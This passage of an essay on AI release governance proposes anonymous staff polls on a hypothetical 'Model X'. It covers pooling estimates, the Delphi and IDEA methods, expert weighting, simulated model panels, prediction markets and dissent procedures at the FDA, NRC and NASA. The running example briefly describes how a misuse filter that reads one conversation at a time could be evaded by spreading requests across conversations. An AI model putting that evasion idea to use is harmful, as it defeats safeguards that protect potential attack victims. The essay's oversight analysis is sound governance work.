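The geometric mean of odds keeps a few high answers from dominating, but it is very sensitive to low ones. If ten of the thirty had entered 0.001 percent instead of 1 percent, the pooled figure would fall from 1.9 percent to about 0.35 percent, while the arithmetic mean would fall only to 5.25 percent. A single answer of 0 would make the pooled figure zero, whatever the other 39 people answered. The Model X form accepts 0, so the organiser would need to set a minimum, such as 0.001 percent, before seeing any answers.

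Which figure is closest to the truth depends on why four people said 40 percent. They may have misread the question or heard the same rumour. Or they may be the only ones who know that the misuse filter reads one conversation at a time. Let w be the chance that the four are right, and assume that 1 percent is right if they are wrong. The risk is then

0.40w + 0.01(1 − w).

The risk is 1.4 percent if w is 1 percent, 4.9 percent if w is 10 percent, and 20.5 percent if w is 50 percent. The median is right only if w is zero, meaning the four are certainly wrong. No pooling formula can determine w from the 40 numbers. But an engineer who reads the four people's reasons might test the filter and find out in an afternoon whether they are right.

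Whatever a minority of high estimates should trigger, the deciders first have to see that it exists. The first page of the results could look like this:

| Chance of the attack | Respondents | Main reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 30 | The model did poorly on most hacking tests; no such attack with the previous model |
| 5% | 6 | The company reran only half the tests after the last change |
| 40% | 4 | The filter can't connect requests that an attacker spreads over many conversations |

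The form needs an optional line beside the probability for the employee's main reason, so that reasons can be matched with estimates. Employees whose reason would identify them can leave the line blank and use the separate comment form.

### The Delphi method

The Delphi method is the best-known way to let people reconsider their answers without meeting. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed it in the early 1950s at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. They asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-type bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and further questionnaires narrowed them to between 167 and 360. Nobody has been able to check the answer, so the study shows that the method brings experts' estimates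 closer together but doesn't show whether it makes them more accurate.

A company could run it for a release as follows:

1. Staff answer alone and give their reasons.
2. The organiser sends everyone the answers and reasons, without names.
3. Staff answer again, and may keep or change their estimates.
4. The organiser repeats this until the answers stop moving, usually after two to four rounds, and summarises the last set.

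Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, also invited people whose answers fell outside the middle half to defend or reconsider them. This draws out the reasons for unusual estimates, but it puts a greater burden on the people who disagree, much as Anthropic's follow-up on Opus 4.6 did. A company can avoid this imbalance by asking everyone for a reason.

Running a second round also complicates the access codes that protect respondents. If each code works for both rounds, the host can see how a person's answer changed, which gives it more information for guessing who that person is. If the organiser issues new codes for the second round, nobody can tell whether the four people at 40 percent changed their minds or just didn't return. Without those four people, the mean of the remaining 36 answers would be 1.7 percent.

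### How feedback wears down a minority

Most of what RAND learned about the method's accuracy comes from experiments with students. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) had groups estimate facts from almanacs, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. Between rounds, participants saw the group's median and the range of the middle half of the answers. In the main comparison, the median became more accurate on 89 questions, became less accurate on 51, and didn't change on 80. In a small comparison with face-to-face discussion, the questionnaires gave the better answer to 13 of 20 questions, which could be due to chance.

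The students' answers converged much more than they improved. Dalkey described two forces acting on a respondent, a pull towards the true answer and a "pull of the median", and found the second much stronger. The further an estimate was from the median, the more likely the respondent was to change it. Dalkey concluded that the groups had converged too much.

For Model X, the four people who answered 40 percent would see that the median is 1 percent and that the middle half of the answers goes no higher than 5 percent. If all four then lowered their answers to 5 percent, the mean would fall from 5.5 to 2 percent, even though nobody had learned anything new about the model. Anyone who saw only the final round might mistake the agreement for evidence about the model's risk.

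In theory, sharing reasons should prevent this. Dalkey tested this with a control group and found that writing and reading reasons did not make the estimates more accurate. But the result is weak evidence against sharing reasons in a staff poll, because an engineer who has watched the filter fail has a private fact that would settle the question, and a student in the study guessing the number of telephones in Africa did not.

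RAND also published a harsh review of the Delphi method, *Delphi Assessment* (1974), in which Sackman called it "an unreliable and scientifically unvalidated technique" and argued for replacing it with more rigorous questionnaires. Part of the difficulty for a staff poll is that Delphi's inventors devised it to obtain the most reliable consensus of a group of experts (Dalkey and Helmer, *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, 1963). A company looking for warnings that only a few people can give doesn't need a consensus, and pressing for one may do harm.

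Dalkey suggested telling respondents only where they stood in the group, for example higher than 90 percent of the others, so that they had no median to aim at. A company could also show the reasons before the numbers. Most importantly, it should give the deciders both the first-round and final answers. The first answers no longer matter much if the four moved to 5 percent after somebody showed that the filter does connect conversations. If they moved without giving a reason, the first answers are probably the better guide to what they know.

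### Discussion and test questions

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) includes the discussion that Delphi leaves out. Experts first research a question and give a private estimate. They then see one another's answers and discuss them, mainly to share evidence and check whether they understood the question the same way. Afterwards each gives a second private estimate, and the organiser averages these without requiring the experts to agree. When estimating a probability, experts give the lowest plausible figure, then the highest, and only then their best guess, so that they consider both directions before settling on a number.

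In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, written for conservation scientists, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues report that the protocol makes expert judgements more accurate. A discussion could quickly reveal that one of the four people who answered 40 percent had counted attacks by any AI model, not just Model X. But the discussion can't be anonymous if people meet. An online thread under random pseudonyms gives some protection, though long posts are easier to trace by their style. It is safer for the testers to discuss the merged list of reasons from the premortem without saying who gave each one, and then for everyone to estimate in private.

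Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method that gives some experts more weight than others. The experts answer test questions from their own field, to which the organiser knows the answers or soon will. For each, they name three values that they think the true answer has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below. With 20 such questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should find about one true answer below the lowest value, nine between the lowest and the middle, nine between the middle and the highest, and one above. The organiser measures how far the actual counts (o) depart from these expected counts (e):

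2 × Σ o × ln(o / e).

Looking up the result in a chi-squared table with three degrees of freedom gives the calibration score, which is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. An expert with counts of 1, 10, 8 and 1 gets 0.22 from the formula and a score of about 0.97. An expert whose ranges are much too narrow, with counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5, gets 20.4 and a score of about 0.0001. Cooke multiplies the score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, so that nobody can do well by giving uselessly wide ones. The product sets the expert's weight, so the overconfident expert would have almost no influence.

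A fair test of the weights must use questions that didn't help to set them. Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke ran such tests on past studies and reported in 2017 that weighting by performance usually beat equal weights.

An AI company could put test questions on the anonymous form itself, so that the organiser can weight each form without knowing who filled it in. One question might ask what share of certain hacking tasks the model completed in a test whose results come out the following week. However, someone who predicts test results well may still be poor at judging rare disasters, and an engineer who knows exactly how the filter fails may be bad at numerical estimates. Cooke's weights could then give almost no influence to the most useful respondent, so a company should use the weights only for an extra pooled figure and read every comment regardless of its author's score.

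### Delphi for AI risk

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), Koessler and Schuett reviewed ten techniques from other industries for use by companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work). They strongly recommended only three, including the Delphi method, which they proposed for particularly important decisions, especially before a company deploys a model. Experts could estimate whether a launch would provoke competitors into releasing similar models, and how much a delay would reduce that risk. OpenAI had consulted professional forecasters on such questions before it launched GPT-4. Koessler and Schuett also suggested using the Delphi method before training, to predict which dangerous abilities a model might acquire.

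They cite a 1999 review by Rowe and Wright, which found that Delphi was usually more accurate than a plain average or an unstructured discussion. But that finding covers known quantities and near-term forecasts. They found only one study of long-term accuracy, in which a panel on American mental health care correctly predicted whether 14 of 18 scenarios would happen over 30 years.

The limits Koessler and Schuett name also apply to a release poll. Experts are especially bad at forecasting unprecedented events, so a company shouldn't take the results at face value. Several rounds can take days to months. Outside experts cost money and often need secret information that a company won't share even under a confidentiality agreement. Employees already have some of that information, but Koessler and Schuett prefer outside forecasters with a strong record. A company could use both by giving a few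 such forecasters the anonymous reasons from its staff poll and asking for their own probabilities.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger exercise using this method. From September to November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of risk in three monthly rounds. Between rounds, they saw charts of everyone's answers, along with the comments without names. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe within five years was at least 10 percent if companies and governments carried on as before. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With practical countermeasures, the average estimate was still above 10 percent for five risks and above 5 percent for all 24.

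These are averages of beliefs, and nobody can check them before 2030. People who study AI risk and volunteer for a survey about it may also be more worried than other experts. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists often put higher probabilities on extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do.

After three rounds, the experts still disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were, although their typical estimates of harm were similar. Saeri and colleagues wrote that Delphi "exposes rather than resolves" such disagreements. This is encouraging for a staff poll because it suggests that people in a minority can keep their view after seeing the whole distribution and one another's comments. But 58 of the 272 experts did not complete all three rounds, and a similar share of a company's staff could easily drop out of its poll.

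The study's answer format is also worth copying. Each expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert could therefore show that they thought a release would probably do little harm but had a 2 percent chance of ending in disaster. They couldn't show this by answering most single questions about how risky a release is.

### Panels of language models

A Delphi study with people takes months, so researchers have tried replacing the people with language models. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 play five different specialists and estimate how well AI agents would do on three sets of hacking tasks. The models' estimates were close to the true results, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 for those two models and typical errors of about five percentage points. The best models are now much more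 capable and might do better.

But the panels were accurate only when they had the right information. When the researchers withheld the names of the agents and the tests, the correlation fell to between −0.40 and 0.30. A simulated panel on Model X would likewise lack anything that staff know but haven't written down. If the briefing doesn't mention that the monitoring team is nine days behind on its alerts, all five simulated specialists will probably assume that the team reads them on time. A more capable model can't fix this by reasoning better. An AI agent that searched the company's internal messages might find some of the missing facts, but staff who knew about the search would have a new reason to keep their doubts out of writing.

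Simulated specialists also agree with one another too readily. Roles played by one model lack the different jobs and evidence that separate people would have. In one test, specialists running on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points at first and by only 0.5 after seeing a summary of the group's views. Lorenz and Fritz found that this narrow spread understated the real uncertainty.

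A company could still use such a panel to test its questionnaire. In a replication of a study on ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay), most of the simulated specialists gave ransom estimates far below those of the human experts. Their written reasoning showed that they had started from the average over all successful attacks, including those in which the victim paid nothing, while the question was about the amount when a victim did pay. After the researchers reworded the question, the estimates moved much closer to the human ones.

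*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) used a panel made up entirely of language models to get probabilities for the separate claims in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. In a small fragment with seven components that all had to hold, 95 percent confidence in the whole required 99.3 percent confidence in each component, since 0.993^7 is about 0.95. The same arithmetic applies when a company polls staff about each safeguard separately. If a release is safe only when seven independent safeguards all work, and staff are 95 percent confident in each, the chance that all seven work is about 70 percent.

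### A prediction market instead of a poll

A company could also run a prediction market, in which employees trade shares that pay, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 20 cents then implies a probability of about 20 percent. Someone who thinks the price is wrong can try to profit by trading, which moves the price. The company doesn't need to decide whose opinion counts for more, because confident people can stake more.

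In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2013), Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied such markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, a maker of chemicals and other basic materials. The markets were generally accurate despite small prizes. The Ford market's forecasts of weekly car sales had a mean squared error (the average of the squared misses) 25 percent lower than the company's experts did, but with six models over 13 weeks, the difference could be due to chance. The Google and Koch markets were also more accurate than the estimates in-house experts made when setting up the bets.

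Google employees were willing to bet against their leaders' plans in the company's prediction market. Google had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive for an important project, and the market's odds of success were poor. At a company meeting, a Google executive drew laughter by claiming to be "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company". Google changed its plans for the job and filled it that quarter.

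But Google's traders were too optimistic overall, especially about whether projects would finish on time. People who worked on a project, and their friends, were more likely to bet on its success. Other well-informed employees, such as programmers at headquarters, tended to bet the other way and made money. Traders were also more optimistic when Google's share price rose. On a day with a 2 percent gain, prices for outcomes that were good for the company rose 3 to 4 percentage points relative to an average day. The bias had largely disappeared by the end of the period studied, as traders gained experience and less successful ones dropped out. Koch's markets, which covered outside events such as commodity prices, had almost no bias from the start. An AI company should therefore expect the most optimism on questions about its own products and safeguards, which are the questions a release poll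 asks.

Rare disasters are hard to bet on for other reasons. If a share trades at 1 cent, someone who thinks that is too high has to tie up 99 cents for six months to earn 1 cent. Few people will bother, so prices of 1 cent and 3 cents may mean much the same. Prizes are also less appealing if the event that triggers them would ruin the company or kill people. A bet on disaster gives an employee a small reason to hope for one and, worse, a reason to keep quiet. The engineer who knows about the filter would make more money by buying shares cheaply before telling anyone. The price might rise to 10 cents without the deciders knowing why.

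A market also needs accounts to pay the winners. Cowgill and Zitzewitz could match Google's trades with the traders' jobs, projects and friendships, which made their study possible but would worry an employee betting against a launch the chief executive supported. Google also couldn't run a company-wide market on a project kept secret from most staff.

Markets are better suited to ordinary questions that will be settled before the launch. Employees could bet on whether the monitoring team will clear its backlog by the planned date, or whether outside testers will get past the misuse filter during a two-week trial. If the price of a bet on the testers succeeding jumped halfway through the trial, the company could ask them what they had found.

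## What the result should do to the release decision

The company should decide how the poll result will affect the release before it sends out the form, because afterwards the choice will depend on whether its leaders like the answers. In the poll on Model X, four of the 40 respondents put the chance of a major cyberattack at 40 percent, while most put it at 1 percent. The people deciding on the release might read this and launch on schedule. The company could instead have promised beforehand to answer the objections in writing, order a second review, delay the launch, or let the staff stop it.

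### Advice the deciders may ignore

Treating the result purely as information is easy and gives respondents hardly any reason to exaggerate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats the votes of its advisory committees this way. These panels of outside experts discuss a drug in public and vote on questions such as whether its benefits outweigh its risks, and the agency then makes the decision itself.

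Members of FDA advisory committees used to vote one after another, so those near the end knew most of the votes before casting their own. Around 2007 the FDA moved to simultaneous voting, in which members all vote at once and then say how they voted and why. This stops early votes from swaying later ones, but members still have to defend their votes in public. An anonymous staff poll avoids both pressures, as long as nobody sees the running totals.

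Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) compared committee votes with the FDA's decisions on drugs from 2010 to 2021 and found that the two agreed in 88 percent of cases. The FDA approved 97 percent of the drugs that committees voted for and about a third of those they voted against. These figures can't show how often a vote changed the FDA's decision, because the agency's own reviewers study the same trials and would often have reached the same conclusion without the vote.

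If the poll is only advisory, leaders who want to launch can ignore it. Boeing had known for two years before the first 737 MAX crash that many of its certification staff felt undue pressure. Employees who see their company ignore one poll also have little reason to answer the next one carefully.

### A written answer to objections

If the people deciding on a release must answer objections in writing, they at least have to read them. The FDA's drug centre, for example, requires a decision-maker who goes against a recommendation to write a memo explaining why, according to *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), a review of dissent procedures for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

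The NRC has a similar procedure called non-concurrence. An employee who helped to write or review a draft can formally object when it comes up for approval. A coordinator then emails the objection to everyone who has to sign off on the draft, and the official who approves it must confirm that they have reviewed the objection before the document goes out. If Google had followed this rule in 2023, the people approving Bard would have received the reviewers' recommendation to block the launch, even if the head of the review group disagreed with it.

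NASA's formal dissent process, adopted after the Columbia accident, can take a dispute further up the hierarchy, as far as NASA's administrator. An employee can accept a decision, disagree but support it, or file a dissent. If they dissent, the two sides write down which facts they agree on and where they differ, and the manager's decision on the dispute becomes part of the project's records. Harrison notes that NASA also accepts anonymous dissents, but measured how well the process worked only through questions in its safety culture surveys. There is therefore no known count of how often a dissent changed an outcome.

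A good answer to staff objections explains what will happen if the objectors are right. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, gave one before a shuttle flight in July 2006. The agency's chief engineer and its head of safety had both recommended against launching because foam could still break off the fuel tank. Griffin overruled them, arguing that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter on the International Space Station and wait for rescue. Partly for that reason, the two officials did not appeal, though they kept their objections on the record. The shuttle landed safely, but that doesn't prove Griffin was right about the foam.

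Deciders can also meet such a duty with a lawyer-written paragraph that has no substance. To make this harder, the company could require them to cite the evidence for each answer, and could publish the answers to staff before the launch. Then the four people who said 40 percent can see whether somebody has tested the filter or merely expressed confidence in it. The deciders don't need to answer each of hundreds of comments, because the organiser can merge those that make the same point, as in a premortem.

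### A second review

If enough people object, the company could have someone outside the launch team check whether they are right. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this through its differing professional opinion process, which lets staff challenge a position the agency has already adopted. A panel studies the objection and reports to a senior manager, who decides.

It is uncertain how often staff objections change a decision. *Review of the NRC's Differing Professional Views and Opinions Program* (Fitzgerald, Boger and colleagues, 2002) examined all 47 cases since 1994 and recommended awards for two employees whose objections had led the NRC to change and improve its decisions. That puts the share at 4 percent or more. It is a minimum because the reviewers were looking for people who deserved more recognition than they had received, and six others had already received enough.

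Staff filed another 28 objections between 2004 and 2014, and the agency decided 24 of them, according to NRC (2014). It did not report how many decisions changed. Of the 12 people who had filed an objection and still worked there, nine answered a survey, and seven said the process had added value to the final decision. The survey left out those who had quit, who may have been less satisfied.

*NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a case that a company should try not to repeat. At the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona, one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The reactor's licence allowed it to run for ten days with a single generator, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) extended this to 21 days and then 62. Troy Pruett, who oversaw the NRC's inspectors at the plant, objected that the extensions broke the agency's own rules.

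Pruett could nominate only one of the four panel members, and management chose the other three. Several of the panel's 18 observations supported him. For example, NRC guidance told staff not even to review requests for more than 14 days, and the agency had turned down a very similar request from another plant. A majority of the panel nevertheless upheld the approval. Lochbaum, a longtime critic of the NRC, found this incomprehensible. The majority may have thought that the staff had broken procedures without making the reactor unsafe. The panel reported about six months after the explosion, long after the 62 days had ended, so even a unanimous report in Pruett's favour would have come too late to shut the reactor down.

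An AI company can avoid the first problem by letting its board or an outside body choose most of the reviewers. The second is harder to avoid, because careful reviews are slow. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that non-concurrences have typically taken 59 business days. The NRC now aims for 11 to 15, and has cut its target for differing professional opinions from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. It ranks objections by their importance to safety, checks whether it has already dealt with the issue, and has staff work on nothing else until they finish. Two trial cases took an average of 7.5 days. Two cases can't show whether the faster reviews are as thorough, but a 7.5-day review would fit into the two weeks suggested earlier between the poll and the announcement of a launch date.

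The company also has to decide how many objections should trigger a review. Suppose 20 people tested the model, and each has a 10 percent chance of objecting even to a perfectly safe release. A threshold of two objections would trigger a review of 61 percent of safe releases, while a threshold of five would trigger a review of only 4 percent. If a serious flaw makes each tester 40 percent likely to object, at least five will object 95 percent of the time, so five is a good threshold here. This calculation assumes that testers decide independently, and the threshold will work less well if they all rely on the same misleading test.

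The company should count only the testers' objections towards this threshold, so that other respondents don't dilute them. But it should review any specific, checkable claim, such as "the filter reads one conversation at a time", even if only one person makes it.

### An automatic delay

With an automatic delay, nobody has to argue for more time while the whole company is working towards a launch date. Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the Challenger launch was unsafe. Under this rule, the managers would have had to wait until somebody had dealt with the engineers' objection.

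Suppose a release could cause $10 billion in harm, a month's delay would cost $100 million, and the extra month would halve the chance of the harm. If that chance is p without a delay, the delay averts an average of

p × 0.5 × $10 billion.

At a risk of 1 percent, the expected benefit of the delay is $50 million, which is less than its cost of $100 million. At 5 percent, the expected benefit is $250 million, so the delay is clearly worthwhile. The break-even point is a risk of 2 percent.

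Suppose the 40 answers about Model X had been about this harm. Their median of 1 percent would favour launching, as would their geometric mean of odds, which gave 1.9 percent, just below the break-even point. Their mean of 5.5 percent would favour waiting. A company that chooses its pooling method after seeing the answers can therefore pick one that supports the decision it wants.

The assumption that a delay halves the risk also needs checking against the answers to question 3 of the Model X form. An employee who puts the risk at 3 percent now and 2.9 percent after a month's delay implies that the delay would avert only $10 million. Another who answers 3 percent and 0.5 percent agrees about the risk of releasing now but implies that the delay would avert $250 million, so their answers support opposite decisions.

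Often the company can do better than either launching or waiting a month. Suppose the deciders see only a 2 percent chance that the four people who answered 40 percent are right, and trust the figure of 1 percent otherwise. The overall risk is then about 1.8 percent, and the delay would avert $89 million, which is less than it costs. But if engineers can find out in two days whether the four are right, that check costs only about $7 million in lost time. If it confirms the flaw, a month's delay averts 0.5 × 40 percent of $10 billion, or $2 billion, at a cost of $100 million. The expected gain from checking is

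0.02 × ($2,000 million − $100 million) = $38 million,

more than five times its cost. So a quick second review can make sense even when a full delay does not.

The main objection to a fixed delay is that its length doesn't depend on the problem. A month is too long for a repair that takes two days and too short for a safeguard that needs rebuilding. Employees who want AI development to slow down in general could also trigger a delay at every release. Waiting can also do harm, for example if hospitals would have used Model X to find holes in their software before criminals did. For most releases, holding the launch until the second review is finished is enough. A longer automatic delay makes more sense when a company plans to publish a model's weights, because it can't take them back.

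### What the arithmetic leaves out

Most of the $10 billion would fall on people outside the company. Suppose lawsuits and lost customers would make the company bear a tenth of it. At a risk of 5 percent, the delay would then save the company only $25 million, and it would lose money by waiting. The risk at which the company would break even on the delay would be 20 percent instead of 2. The gap between the total harm and the company's share is widest for the worst disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth. To judge whether a release is right, and not only whether it is profitable, deciders have to count all the harm.

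They should count benefits to outsiders in the same way. Customers often gain more from a product than they pay for it, so a month's delay can cost society more than $100 million. The launch team will know these benefits well and may overstate them, which is a reason to have somebody else estimate the cost of waiting.

Some losses can't be included in a comparison of costs and benefits. People who might die in an attack on a hospital have not agreed to the risk, and many would object to trading their lives against a month of sales, however valuable. Competitors' responses are also hard to quantify. A delay might let a less careful company launch first, or make it easier for others to wait too.

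Small risks also add up over many releases. If a company launches ten models, each with an independent 1.9 percent chance of causing the disaster, every launch is below the break-even point of 2 percent, but the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.981^10, or about 17 percent. The board should therefore consider the total risk over a year as well as the risk from the next launch.

### A veto

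The best argument for a veto is that all of these options leave the final decision with people who may gain from the launch. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on their safety practices, urges OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. The index also says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release independently of the company's executives.

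If a company wants somebody to be able to overrule the chief executive on a release, it should give that power to a named, independent body and send it the poll results. Such a body can study secret evidence, question the people who ran the tests and explain its decision afterwards. Several hundred anonymous employees can't do this, and nobody could hold them responsible for wrongly blocking or allowing a release. Giving the poll a veto would also tempt respondents to distort their answers and managers to hire people who never object.

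For an ordinary release, the evidence favours requiring the company to answer every substantial objection in writing, and to hold a second review before launch if enough testers object or anyone reports a serious, checkable flaw. These rules would give staff real influence over the decision but little to gain by exaggerating.

### Who sees the result

A summary can lose its warning on the way up, as it did at Transocean before the Deepwater Horizon blowout. The organiser should therefore send the same results to the executives and the board at the same moment. Different readers need different amounts of detail:

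| Reader | What they get | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety officer, chief executive and board | All the answers, and comments in the form each respondent allowed | Before the decision |
| Outside reviewer | The same, plus the wording and response rates | Before the decision |
| Staff | Totals and the deciders' written answers | Before the launch |
| Regulator | Totals and the deciders' written answers | By the launch |
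| Public | Totals, wording and response rates | In the system card |

The poll's comments should go to fewer people than its totals because a comment may describe a weakness that attackers could use. Publishing the totals still lets outsiders see whether the system card matches what the staff think.

A safety officer who also runs research or products has a stake in the launch. The European Union's code of practice for the most capable AI models, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, addresses this by separating the roles. A company can meet the code's requirement for clear responsibilities partly by having a board committee or independent body oversee the risks, and an executive who doesn't run research or products monitor how the company manages them. They would be the natural people to receive the poll results. If Anthropic extended its rules on reviewing Risk Reports to cover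 polls, its Long-Term Benefit Trust could pass the results to the outside reviewers it approves.

### Leaks, lawsuits and share prices

Company lawyers may advise against running the poll. Somebody could leak a result such as "30 percent of staff would stop the release" without the response rate or the reasons. After an accident, victims who sue in an American court can demand relevant internal documents, and a poll in which employees predicted the accident would be among the most damaging. Sending a copy to a lawyer would probably not exempt the poll, since legal privilege protects requests for legal advice, not routine business records.

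A publicly traded company doesn't have to publish every internal opinion, but it may not mislead shareholders about things that matter to them. If it praised its safeguards in a financial filing while most of its testers expected them to fail, a shareholder could use the poll as evidence of fraud. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

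Not polling staff gives a company less legal protection than it seems to, because employees still write messages about their worries, talk to journalists and testify. California's lawsuit against OpenAI already quotes current and former staff. A company that polled its staff, found a problem and fixed it would also have good evidence that it took care. The legal danger is greatest for a company that asks and then ignores the answers, which is another reason to answer objections in writing.

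A company can manage some of the remaining risk. If it publishes its poll totals with every system card, reporters have less to gain from a leak, and publication itself doesn't signal trouble. The company can also bar employees who have seen an alarming result from trading its shares until the result is public.

Lawmakers could go further by protecting the polls themselves from use in lawsuits. Under a federal law from 2005, American hospitals can report errors to patient safety organisations, and patients who sue generally can't use those reports, though they can still use their medical records. A similar law for AI companies could protect individual answers and comments but let courts see test results and the deciders' written answers. Companies would then be more willing to run polls, and employees would be more willing to answer them. But people harmed by a model would lose useful evidence,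 so the protection is easier to justify if the company has to show the poll to a regulator. If the law also required every large developer to run a poll, no company would look worse than its rivals for running one.

### What the rules now require

None of the main rules on frontier AI is known to require a company to ask its staff about a particular release. Their provisions on staff deal mostly with channels for employees who decide to speak up.

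For example, Anthropic has a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), under the version published in December 2025, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the company's president if they concerned that officer. That version did not cover other kinds of misconduct. In March 2026 Anthropic posted a newer version with more ways to report. Four of the six major AI companies that AIWI follows had not published any such policy by the end of 2025.

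SB 53 requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to provide an anonymous reporting channel. According to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the developer must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with those whom a report accuses of wrongdoing.

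The channel has three gaps that matter for a release. It is only for employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a product engineer may have no right to use it. The employee must also believe that the company has broken the law's rules on frontier AI or is creating a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Finally, a company could release a model weeks before the next quarterly report reaches its board.

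Even a channel without these gaps works only if somebody uses it. The NRC received only two or three differing professional opinions a year, although it makes hundreds or thousands of decisions. In its staff survey, 15 percent said they would be unwilling to use the process. On another question, 18 percent thought using it could affect their careers and 46 percent were unsure. Nobody can tell from 28 objections in a decade how many employees disagreed with a decision and kept quiet. Harrison reports that the people interviewed at the NRC broadly agreed that the number of objections can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. A poll is easier to interpret because it goes to everyone.

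The EU code lists anonymous staff surveys among several examples of how to recognise a healthy risk culture. The surveys should show that employees feel comfortable raising concerns, know where to take them and understand the company's safety framework. A company could get excellent results on all three without learning that its testers expect Model X to fail, but it could add the release questions to a survey it already runs. Under the code, companies that have signed it should also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the EU's AI Office on request. Those records could include how they responded to a poll.

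New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that amendments signed in March brought the act closer to California's law and gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad authority to make and enforce rules. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It is not yet clear whether the department will make rules about consulting staff.

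California's SB 53 offers a way to make a voluntary promise binding. It requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they review risks and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. A developer that breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a company wrote into its framework that it would poll its staff before each release and answer their objections, California's attorney general could take it to court for skipping the poll. The company could later drop the promise, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

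## How to tell whether the poll works

Even a well-run poll will mislead the people deciding on the release if employees are bad at the kind of estimate it requires. METR's experiments on AI and programming give good reason to worry about this, because skilled participants misjudged their own work.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 16 developers, who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task.

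The developers expected AI to shorten the work by 24 percent, and afterwards they thought it had shortened it by 20 percent. The tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI. Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate. Economists predicted a saving of 39 percent, and machine-learning specialists predicted 38 percent.

The slowdown is less certain than the misjudgement. Its confidence interval ran from 2 to 39 percent, the projects were unusually large and demanding, and the developers used AI tools from early 2025. In a later post, METR (2025) called "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust conclusion than the claim that AI slows developers down.

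The follow-up, which METR (2026) began in August 2025, had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the ten developers who returned from the first trial took about 18 percent less time, and the 47 new ones took about 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals included no effect. The study lost developers who refused to work without AI, and many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held some tasks back. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Because of these missing developers and tasks, the follow-up can't show whether developers still overestimate how much time AI saves them.

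In METR's 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR would like to survey the same people again and compare their forecasts with their later reports. That would test whether their answers are consistent but not whether they are accurate, because both figures would be their own estimates.

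### From productivity to risk

Estimating a risk differs from the developers' task. They had to compare how long a job took with how long it would have taken otherwise, and nobody did the same job twice. If an employee predicts a cyberattack, somebody can eventually check whether it happened. But the developers had years of practice with similar tasks, and hardly anyone has practice with AI disasters, so estimates of a rare catastrophe could easily be worse than the developers' estimates of their own speed.

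The developers and both groups of experts were wrong in the same direction, which is a serious problem for a poll because averaging cancels out errors that differ from person to person but not errors that everyone shares. If the whole staff wrongly trusts a misuse filter because it held up on the last model, asking 500 people instead of 50 won't correct the error.

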